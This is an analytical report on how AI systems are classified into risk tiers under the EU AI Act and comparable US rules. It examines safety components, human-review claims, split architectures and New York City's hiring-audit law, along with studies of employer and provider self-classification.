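A provider has less control over the tier of AI in regulated products. That tier often depends on whether the AI is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment. Before the 2026 amendments, Article 3(14) gave two alternative tests for a safety component, and the European Commission explains both in its draft.

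A component passes the first test if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. An example is a camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone enters its cell. The evidence is the same as for Annex III: instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. The Commission rates the provider's control over the result as high.

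Under the second test, a component counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. An authority would look at the system's architecture and how it can fail. The Commission rates the provider's control as lower under this test than under the first. For instance, a company may describe its lift-door software as a way to move passengers efficiently, but the software is still a safety component if a malfunction could close the door on someone.

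The draft's example of a gas appliance shows the difference between the tests. An AI system in a household boiler adjusts combustion so that the boiler burns less gas. Saving energy is not a safety function, so the system does not meet the first test. It meets the second if, given the boiler's design, a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. An AI system that learns when the household is at home and schedules the heating meets neither test if its failure would only leave people cold or raise their bills.

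The boiler's manufacturer cannot avoid the second test by rewriting the manual. It could add an independent shut-off valve that keeps the boiler safe whatever the AI does. On the draft's reasoning, the AI might then no longer be a safety component. Adding the valve would not be scope-shaping, because it would also reduce the danger. The manufacturer still has some room to argue, because the Commission requires a failure to be more than a theoretical possibility but gives no figure for how likely it must be.

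Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a third-party assessment by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The Commission considers that this changes how the manufacturer proves compliance but not whether the AI system is high-risk. On that reading, a toy maker could not use this option to lower the tier of an AI safety component.

Annex III has no equivalent of the failure test. If it did, a document assistant might be high-risk whenever a bad ranking could unfairly deprive someone of a job, whatever its terms of use. But an engineer can study what happens when a boiler's software fails because the boiler's use rarely varies. The consequences of a bad document ranking depend on whether the documents are invoices or CVs, and the provider may not know which they are. A failure test for general-purpose software would therefore need to limit the uses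 it covered, which would bring back much of the dispute about purpose.

### What the 2026 amendments changed for products

The draft guidelines quote the definition of a safety component as it stood in May, which the Digital Omnibus has since narrowed. According to the European Parliament, the definition now covers only AI systems likely to have a negative impact. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, an article from a European transport technology partnership, describes an explicit exclusion for systems used solely for user convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists a new Article 6(1a) among the changes, which apply from 2 August 2028.

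The boiler's classification could depend on the word "solely". Its manufacturer could argue that the combustion software solely optimises performance, and so falls under the exclusion however dangerous its failure would be. If courts accepted that, the manufacturer would regain the control it lost under the failure test. An authority could reply that software whose failure can produce carbon monoxide is likely to have a negative impact and does more than optimise. The authority's reading fits a product safety law better. The heating scheduler would stay outside the high-risk tier on either reading.

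The amendments also changed the rules for machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery and its AI safety components. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, by August 2028 according to Ståhl and Romani. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

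Their example is a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes. It fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, and it leaves no record of why. They warn that narrowing the definition further could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The present exclusion should not have that effect, even if a manufacturer markets the brakes as "driver assistance", because a system that exists to prevent collisions is not solely for convenience or general assistance.

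### How a narrow purpose moves duties to the customer

Article 25(1), as the European Commission summarises it, can turn a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into a provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

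Who is responsible therefore depends partly on how the original vendor words its materials. If an employer ranks applicants with the assistant advertised for any document, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer has only a deployer's duties. If the employer instead uses the invoice assistant, whose vendor has excluded hiring, the employer may become the provider and would then have to meet the high-risk requirements for software it did not write.

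The vendor also benefits from the exclusion in a second way. Under Article 25(2), a vendor whose customer becomes the provider normally has to cooperate, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. But it does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

An employer whose software is already high-risk can often avoid a substantial modification by prompting the software instead of retraining it, as Yew and colleagues expected. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An employer that retrains a ranking tool on its own past hiring decisions may change the tool's accuracy and biases. If the employer only types "prefer candidates with warehouse experience",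 it leaves the model as the provider assessed it and is probably using the tool as the provider intended.

Prompting is a weaker defence for an employer that uses the invoice assistant, because the third situation depends on a change of purpose, and a prompt can change what people use a system for without altering the model. If the employer writes a standing instruction to score every CV from one to ten and gives all its hiring managers access, it has in practice built a recruitment tool without training a model.

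The employer can argue that breaking the provider's terms is misuse and doesn't change the system's intended purpose, because the Act defines that purpose by what the provider specifies. This argument fits a recruiter who pastes in five CVs one afternoon better than it fits the company-wide scoring tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may show when it would treat such use as a change of purpose.

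That distinction matters because, if the employer has only misused the assistant, nobody has the high-risk duties. The vendor excluded the use, the employer has not become a provider, and a deployer's high-risk duties apply only if the system is high-risk.

There is a reasonable case for placing the duty on the customer. The employer chose to rank people with a tool sold for invoices, knows the job and the applicants, and can stop using it that way. If the vendor remained responsible for every use it had forbidden, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements for almost any flexible product or police its customers closely, which would make many harmless products more expensive.

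The case against is that the customer often cannot do the work. An employer with 40 staff cannot examine the training data of a model it rents over the internet, or correct bias in that data. Every customer would also have to repeat the work. The Commission's researchers estimated a cost of €29,277 a year for one system, so 500 employers would together spend about €14.6 million a year, although each would have to do some tasks, such as overseeing the results, anyway. An authority would also have to find out what 500 companies do internally instead of examining one vendor.

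Placing the duty on the customer works best when the vendor genuinely excludes hiring and the customer is an exception, and works badly when the vendor can see that hiring is a common use and keeps earning money from it. A vendor that hosts the software could detect much of this use and either block it or accept a provider's duties. The draft guidelines do not require it to choose, because they judge the exclusion by how the vendor presents the product, without considering what it learns from its customers after the sale.

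## Describing the human role and the architecture

A vendor of exam-marking software can hardly hide what its product is for, because its customers are schools and Annex III lists the evaluation of learning outcomes as a high-risk use. The vendor can still aim for a lower tier by saying that the software contributes little to the decision, for example that it only prepares the papers or that a teacher decides the final mark.

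### The Article 6(3) filter

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says there is no separate assessment of risk, so a system that meets a condition is not high-risk even if some risk remains. But the Commission reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They apply only to Annex III uses, so the maker of an AI medical device cannot rely on them.

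Under the first condition, the system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts school applications by the year group on the form meets this condition because it does not assess the applicant. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders, such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", can also meet it. If that software also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it no longer qualifies, even though it still appears only to sort them. The label is a judgement about the evidence, and a busy official may never open the files labelled "less useful".

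The second condition covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. A tool that checks a teacher's finished exam paper for ambiguous wording qualifies, as long as it does not change the content or difficulty. A tool that re-marks essays after the teacher and proposes new grades does not qualify, even though it runs after the human, because the Commission distinguishes improving a result from reviewing it. The software must not aim at a materially different result or change anyone's rights or legal or economic position, and changing a grade from fail to pass could do both.

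A system can also qualify if it detects patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. For example, software might compare a teacher's grades over time and flag a group of students who received unusually low marks for the same work. A person then investigates and may change the grades, so this condition allows the software more influence than the other conditions do. But the reviewer must look at the evidence behind the original decision, and the software may only compare decisions. A benefits tool does not qualify if it infers from old cases which criteria officials apply and then proposes how to decide a new claim.

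The last condition is that the system performs a preparatory task. A tool meets this condition if it shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance without analysing the claim. A tool that reads the claim and ends its summary with "probably eligible" does not, even if its vendor calls it a research assistant. The Commission considers the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgement. A summary with no recommendation is harder to classify, because what it leaves out may also influence the official.

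None of the four conditions exempts a system from high-risk classification if it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as reliability, economic situation or performance at work. A customs tool that scores the risk of incoming consignments evaluates goods, not people, though it may look like profiling. A tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions seems to fit the third condition. But if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and is high-risk, whatever it does with the applicants.

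In practice, this bar may matter more than the conditions. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that systems for recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually profile people in some way. If authorities agree, few systems in those areas will pass the filter unless they only handle files. Providers can still dispute whether a system profiles people, because the Commission accepts that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling.

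### An exam marker in three parts

Suppose a company sells a service for marking final school exams. A text extractor turns scanned handwriting into typed text. A scoring agent then compares each answer with the marking scheme, looks up facts when necessary, and proposes a mark. A teacher sees the answer and the proposed mark, then approves or changes the mark.

| Part | Tier if taken alone | Tier within the service |
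|---|---|---|
| Text extractor | Not high-risk, because it only changes the format of data | High-risk, because the mark depends on its text |
| Scoring agent | High-risk, because it evaluates learning outcomes and meets no condition | High-risk |
| Teacher | None, because a teacher is not an AI system | No effect on the tier |

The provider might register the extractor under the filter and argue that the teacher, not the agent, awards the mark. The European Commission rejects this approach in its draft. It treats several AI systems as one if their joint purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and states that "split architectures are assessed as a whole". The extractor then loses its exemption, which is sensible because if it reads "now" where a student wrote "not", the agent may mark a correct answer wrong.

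A component keeps its exemption if it is genuinely separable and its output does not feed into the decision. The same extractor would stay outside the high-risk tier if a school used it only to archive old papers. If the school bought the extractor and the agent from different vendors and connected them itself, the combination would still be high-risk under the draft. It is less clear who the provider would be, a question for the Commission's separate guidelines on Article 25.

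The provider could also divide the scoring itself. One agent might list the points in an answer, a second match them to the marking scheme, and a third add up the marks. Each task sounds procedural, but together they produce the grade. The draft extends the same principle to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields argues in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) that modular design and agents therefore do not let providers avoid the high-risk tier.

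Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reached a similar result from the Act itself before the Commission published its draft. The Act does not define agents, and they argue that the duties attached to an agent depend on the domain it works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects, since most agents have similar architectures. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. For the provider of such an agent, a low classification may be the only way to sell it, which is a much stronger incentive than saving the cost of compliance.

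Some changes to the service would lower the tier for good reason. If schools used it only for practice exercises, it would be giving feedback and would fall outside Annex III, unless teachers counted the results towards a grade. Or the teacher could mark every paper first, and the software could then flag arithmetic slips and marks that look out of line with earlier ones. That version could rely on the second or third condition, and the student's mark would start from a teacher's own reading of the answer.

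One of the Commission's examples exempts a tool that calculates a student's final grade for the year from earlier marks and their weights, as a narrow procedural task. The tool produces the number that matters most to the student, but people have already made every judgement behind it. (If it only computes a weighted average, it may not be an AI system at all.) A scoring agent is not comparable, even if its provider calls it a "grade calculator", because it awards the points that it adds up.

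### A reviewer who rarely disagrees

A provider can advertise that teachers make every decision even if they approve 998 of every 1,000 marks the software proposes. Under the draft, the teacher's role does not affect whether the use falls within Annex III, because adding a person does not change what the software is for. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a provider that cites it to escape the tier is offering part of what the tier already requires. The human role counts only as evidence for the filter, for example when it shows that the software refines work a person has already finished.

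Yew and colleagues describe a more ambitious version of this move, in which a firm claims that its system falls outside the Act altogether. The Act defines an AI system as operating "with varying levels of autonomy", so a firm might add a human "veneer" to its model and argue that software that only gives advice has no autonomy. This argument looks weak. Nannini and colleagues read "varying levels" as including agents that need a person to confirm every action. The definition also lists recommendations among a system's possible outputs, which would make little sense if it excluded software that only advises people.

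The approval rate alone cannot show whether the reviewer makes the service safer. A teacher who agrees with 99.8% of the tool's suggestions may be working with an excellent tool or may have stopped reading. To distinguish these cases, someone has to know which suggestions were wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 45% for the very experienced.

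A hiring experiment bears more directly on the claims that recruitment vendors make. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates in 1,526 scenarios, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with racially neutral ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The participants were not hiring for their own companies, but the result still weakens vendors' claims that a recruiter's final choice will remove the software's bias.

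Reviewers help in some settings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining the two tended to improve results when the person was better at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. An experienced teacher may therefore catch many of the errors a mediocre essay-marking tool makes, but add little to a very accurate one.

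Suppose the scoring agent gets 500 marks wrong out of 10,000. A teacher who corrects 20% of the errors leaves 400 wrong marks, and one who corrects 45% leaves 275. These correction rates come from mammography, so they only illustrate the scale. Both teachers lower the risk, as long as they don't change many correct marks to wrong ones, but most of the errors still reach students in both cases.

### Should real human review count?

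A provider could fairly object that the Commission gives too little credit for good human review. Article 6(3) is about whether a system materially influences the outcome. If a skilled teacher reads every answer, forms a view and often overrules the software, the software has less influence than when the teacher just clicks "approve". Putting both versions in the same tier also gives the provider less reason to build the better one.

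The provider classifies the product before selling it, but the customer employs the reviewer. A provider can write in its manual that teachers should read every answer, but a school can make that impossible by giving each teacher 600 papers to review in a weekend, and the provider may never find out. If the tier depended on the quality of review, neither the provider nor an authority could observe that quality when the product reached the market. Every provider would also have a reason to promise careful reviewers.

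The filter already credits human review when the product's design makes that review easier to verify. For example, software that shows its comparison only after the teacher has entered a mark leaves the first judgement to the teacher, and an authority can confirm this by using the product. A rule could go further and accept evidence from tests with planted errors, if the provider repeated the tests with real customers. Until providers can produce such evidence, it is reasonable to treat human review as a safeguard within the high-risk tier, where the provider must design for it, rather than as a reason to exempt a system from that tier.

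### Wrapping a model in ordinary software

A provider can also surround its model with conventional software. The Act's recitals exclude "simpler traditional software systems" and systems based on rules defined only by people from the definition of an AI system. Yew and colleagues expect some firms to exploit this. They call the tactic "reverse AI-washing" because companies more often exaggerate how much AI they use.

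In a recruitment product, a language model might read each CV and produce a few labels, such as "four years' experience" and "weak leadership". An ordinary program would then reject anyone with weak leadership or less than three years' experience. The vendor could show an inspector the final step, a short list of rules in plain language, and argue that the product only applies those rules.

The recital does not support this, because it covers rules defined "solely by natural persons". A person may have written the rule about leadership, but the model determined which candidates counted as weak at it. The product as a whole still infers its output from the CV, so it is an AI system under the Act. The Commission's principle on split systems may also apply to the vendor's product, although that principle addresses combinations of several AI systems and fits a single model inside ordinary software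 less well.

The argument is stronger if the model runs only in advance. Yew and colleagues mention AI that generates static data, which conventional software such as a keyword search then looks up. For example, a vendor might score a database of candidates overnight and let recruiters search the stored scores during the day. The search tool infers nothing, but the overnight model is still an AI system for evaluating candidates, and the vendor would have to explain why that purpose doesn't count.

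The hardest version to classify is one in which a model analyses past hiring decisions and suggests a scoring table, a manager edits and adopts the table, and the vendor sells a program that contains only the table. The manager could honestly claim to have defined the rules. An authority could reply that the rules came from data and that, under the recitals, deriving a model or algorithm from data is a form of inference. The classification might depend on how much the manager changed. Meanwhile, any bias in the old decisions could pass into the table, and rejected applicants would have none of the protections of the high-risk tier.

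### Decision-factor tests in US states

Whether some American rules apply depends mainly on how much the tool contributes to a decision. A 2024 Colorado law covered AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, an important decision about matters such as jobs, loans or education. A factor was substantial if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. On 14 May 2026, before that law took effect, Colorado's governor signed a replacement that rewrote this test.

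The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated technology used to "materially influence" such a decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people. The law firm Baker Botts also lists scoring, recommending and classifying. The law excludes clerical uses and administrative tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

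| Test | What the tool's output must do | Ranking tool, recruiter makes final choice |
|---|---|---|
| EU filter | Materially influence the outcome | Covered |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Assist in the decision and be capable of altering it | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome | Covered, though the employer may dispute the effect |
| "Controlling" factor | Control the decision | Arguably not covered |

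The move from "capable of altering" to "affects" lets an employer argue that the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway, so the ranking had no effect. The applicant will struggle to prove otherwise. The state attorney general can narrow this gap by defining the term further in regulations.

The last row of the table reflects a proposal by Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software. Yew and colleagues report that the proposed policies would apply only to AI that is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. They note that this could let Workday argue that the rules don't cover a product that gathers signals from several AI tools. Under such a test, almost any human reviewer would help the vendor, because a recruiter who can pick someone else arguably controls the decision. Lobbying for that wording is lawful, and a company that succeeds does not need to redesign or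 redescribe its product. New York City's hiring law also uses a narrow test of the tool's role.

Colorado's new law is harder to avoid by splitting a product into components. Anyone who designs or markets a component for use in a covered system counts as a developer, so a company that sells a CV reader for a ranking product has duties under the law. A company has no such duties if its general-purpose component ends up in the product without its actual knowledge. This exception is fair to suppliers of ordinary parts, but it also gives them a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

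There is also less to gain by avoiding the new law, because it dropped the old law's risk management and impact assessments and mainly requires documentation, notices and explanations. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, for human review. The reviewer needs training, authority to overturn the decision and access to the main evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. Most token reviewers would fail these criteria, but in Colorado the criteria apply to an appeal after the decision, and meeting them does not take the tool outside the law.

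Another Colorado law, the Colorado Privacy Act, does attach consequences to the human role. It lets people opt out of certain profiling if the decision is "solely automated" or "human reviewed". A company can refuse the request if the processing is "human involved", which requires that a person meaningfully consider the data and be able to change the outcome. A company that wants to avoid opt-outs therefore has a reason to describe its reviewers as involved.

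The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, which began as a challenge to the 2024 law, could delay it.

### Medical software and the clinician's review

The human role carries more weight as a ground for exemption in American medical law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for them, and the developer must not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

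Yew and colleagues cite this exemption as a precedent for human veneers, since a developer can escape device regulation by placing a clinician at the end of the process. The exemption requires that the doctor be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, so a signature alone is not enough. A drug recommendation shown with the guideline and test results behind it gives the doctor something to check, unlike an unexplained score. But a tired doctor may still follow a well-explained recommendation without reading the explanation.

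The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. Under its revised guidance, the agency does not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add bad alternatives to the screen. The clinician's independent judgement also becomes more important, because there is no second option to prompt doubt about the first.

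### Tesla's driver

The tiers of driving automation depend almost entirely on the human role. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver takes over when prompted. California's permits for autonomous vehicles, which require holders to report on testing, begin at Level 3.

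In letters from late 2020, later released under public records law, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2. It sold the same feature to customers as part of a package called "Full Self-Driving". The classification was defensible because the feature needed constant supervision, but the name suggested that it didn't. Level 2 depends on the driver watching the road, and a driver who believes the name may do so less carefully.

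The DMV brought a case against Tesla in 2022 over its advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless Tesla corrected its use of the name "Autopilot". By then, Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

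California treated the contradiction between Tesla's low-tier classification and its self-driving marketing as false advertising, so Tesla kept the classification and changed the marketing. The case never settled whether a car sold as self-driving should have faced the rules for autonomous vehicles. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines for Annex III, a similar contradiction would count against the low classification.

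## What has been measured about self-classification

Whether New York City's law on hiring software applies also depends on the human role. Employers have had to decide whether it covers them since July 2023, and their decisions are the closest thing to direct evidence of how organisations classify their own systems. The deployer decides because the law's duties fall on the employer using the software, not the vendor selling it.

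### New York's weighting test

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software whose "simplified output", such as a score or ranking, is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

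The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted its final rules in April 2023. They limit "substantially assist or replace" to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

In ordinary English, a score that counts for 30% of a hiring decision substantially assists it, but under the rules the tool may fall outside the law if the interview and the candidate's experience count for 35% each. If the employer raises the score's weight to 40% and lowers the other two to 30%, the law covers the same software. Only the employer knows these weights, and many recruiters have probably never written any down, so an employer can honestly choose between several descriptions of what its recruiters do.

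The drafting both narrowed and widened the law. The department's second draft changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus", but the final version widened the technical part of that definition. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York City Issues Proposed Regulations* (2022), the first draft had covered only tools in which a computer also refined the inputs.

The rules require an audit even if an employer uses the tool only for early screening. Suppose 500 people apply and recruiters read the 30 highest-ranked CVs. The score was the only factor for the other 470 applicants, even though the employer may call it a minor factor in choosing among the 30. The lawyer K.C. Halm made a similar argument in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade press report from September 2023.

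### How employers responded

Fleischer-Black also spoke to Paul White, who audits companies' hiring practices. White said that several clients put aside their audits after the final rules changed a definition, reasoning that their recruiters were involved enough for the law not to apply. This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test, because the companies had been preparing to comply until the wording changed.

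This evidence is one auditor's account of unnamed clients, and he did not say whether they had also changed how they hired. The department's list of the April changes does not include the weighting test, so some clients may have been reacting to a draft becoming final.

Other companies discussed not using the tools for New York jobs, which would remove both their duties under the law and the software's risk to those applicants. Some may have reasoned that they had to show the audit only to candidates, but that is hard to reconcile with the law, which requires employers to post the summary publicly on a website.

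Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), tested how much a job applicant could find out. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

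The students found audit reports for 18 of the employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The search could not have found everything. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants, and they found two of the audit reports only because employers answered the emails.

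### Why silence was not a breach

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing from about 95% of the employers. Under the law's text, only some of these reasons would mean that an employer broke the law, so the result does not show that all of those employers did.

| Why the students found nothing | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It does not use hiring software of this kind | No |
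| It uses such software but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its use |
| It has decided that its use falls outside the law | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking for or waiting on an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and is withholding it | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not over the notice, but it must still publish the audit |
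| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Depends on how hard they are to find |

Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a disclosure is missing because an employer broke the rule or because its system falls outside it. They can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. If only the 14 employers with New York jobs and a published audit used covered tools, the rate was 100%. Fleischer-Black mentions studies in which three-quarters of large companies use such tools. If the same share of the 267 employers did, the rate was 7%.

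The employers' replies are the only direct count of self-classification. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied an audit, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The 23 may include employers with no hiring software, so the figure does not show how many had software and judged that the law did not cover it.

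A few employers published statements that help explain their reasoning. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool. Others announced that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That does not exempt them, because the law also applies when a tool's score outweighs every other criterion or overrules a person's decision. These employers may have misread the rules or chosen wording that sounds like an exemption.

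The audits that employers withheld are better evidence of strategy. An audit reports impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8, the level below which American regulators and courts often suspect discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fell below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish the audit.

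Those clients had a financial reason to stay silent, since an unfavourable audit could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. These employers had accepted that the law covered them, so withholding an audit was not misclassification. But an employer that fears a bad result can avoid the audit by deciding that its tool falls outside the law, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that withheld its audit.

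### The state's audit of enforcement

By September 2024, around 25 companies had filed audits under New York City's law on AI hiring tools, and the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025.

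The city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where companies posted the results. One company could have several potential violations, so the count does not show how many of the 32 may have broken the law.

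More importantly for self-classification, all 32 companies were known to have published an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, note that the department found them in publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller therefore showed that the department was bad at checking employers that had tried to comply, but neither of them tested employers that had decided the law did not cover them.

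Complaints were unlikely to expose those employers. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Even a complaint that reaches the department may not expose an employer, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it relied mainly on complaints and received very few. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could reveal how much a score counts. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

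The department may have more power than it has used. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not let it investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask a sample of silent employers how they use their software. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

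### Classifying systems under the AI Act

Providers do not yet have to classify high-risk systems under the AI Act, so the research covers people who classify them with little at stake. It therefore helps measure how much misclassification could result from confusion alone.

The German initiative appliedAI made an early attempt, classifying more than 100 business systems under drafts of the AI Act. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The final Act and the later draft guidelines settle some of these questions, so the 40% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

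Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They built a web tool that turns the Act's final text into a series of questions, with definitions, examples and the option to contact an expert. Eleven employees used it to classify real projects, including a system that detects fights on trains, while researchers watched. Another 67 then used a revised version on their own.

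The researchers saw several people misread a term and reach the wrong tier, but they did not publish an error rate. Of the 67 unobserved users, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 users named the question about whether other EU product laws require a third-party assessment, which matters for AI in Annex I products. In the observed group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool on their own.

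Some of the mistakes probably led to a tier that was too high. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse the system rather than what it was intended for. A provider trying to escape the rules would be unlikely to make that mistake. Other participants were unsure of an answer and may have given a wrong one, which could make the tier too high or too low.

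The largest recent survey is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of German start-ups. The researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from public descriptions of 628 companies and gave each company the tier of its riskiest use. They could not classify 69 companies. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

The institute contrasts the 25.4% with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, but the 25.4% is a share of companies, not applications. The companies averaged 3.9 uses each. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of companies would have at least one high-risk use. Uses within a company are not really independent, but the example shows that the two figures are compatible. The researchers also did not consider the Article 6(3) filter,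 which would move some companies out of the high-risk tier.

Five language models voted on the tier of each use, and two people then reviewed the result. The final labels matched the models' for 501 companies, or 89.6%. In 55 of the 58 disagreements, the reviewers moved a company from the high-risk tier to a lower one. They never moved a company up into the high-risk tier. However, they saw the models' answer before giving their own, so they may have accepted some wrong suggestions, like the radiologists in the mammography experiment.

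The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a language model on constructed scenarios with known answers. When the model classified a system as high-risk, it was right 82% of the time, and it found 88% of the high-risk systems. It had trouble separating the two lower tiers, which the Act defines less clearly.

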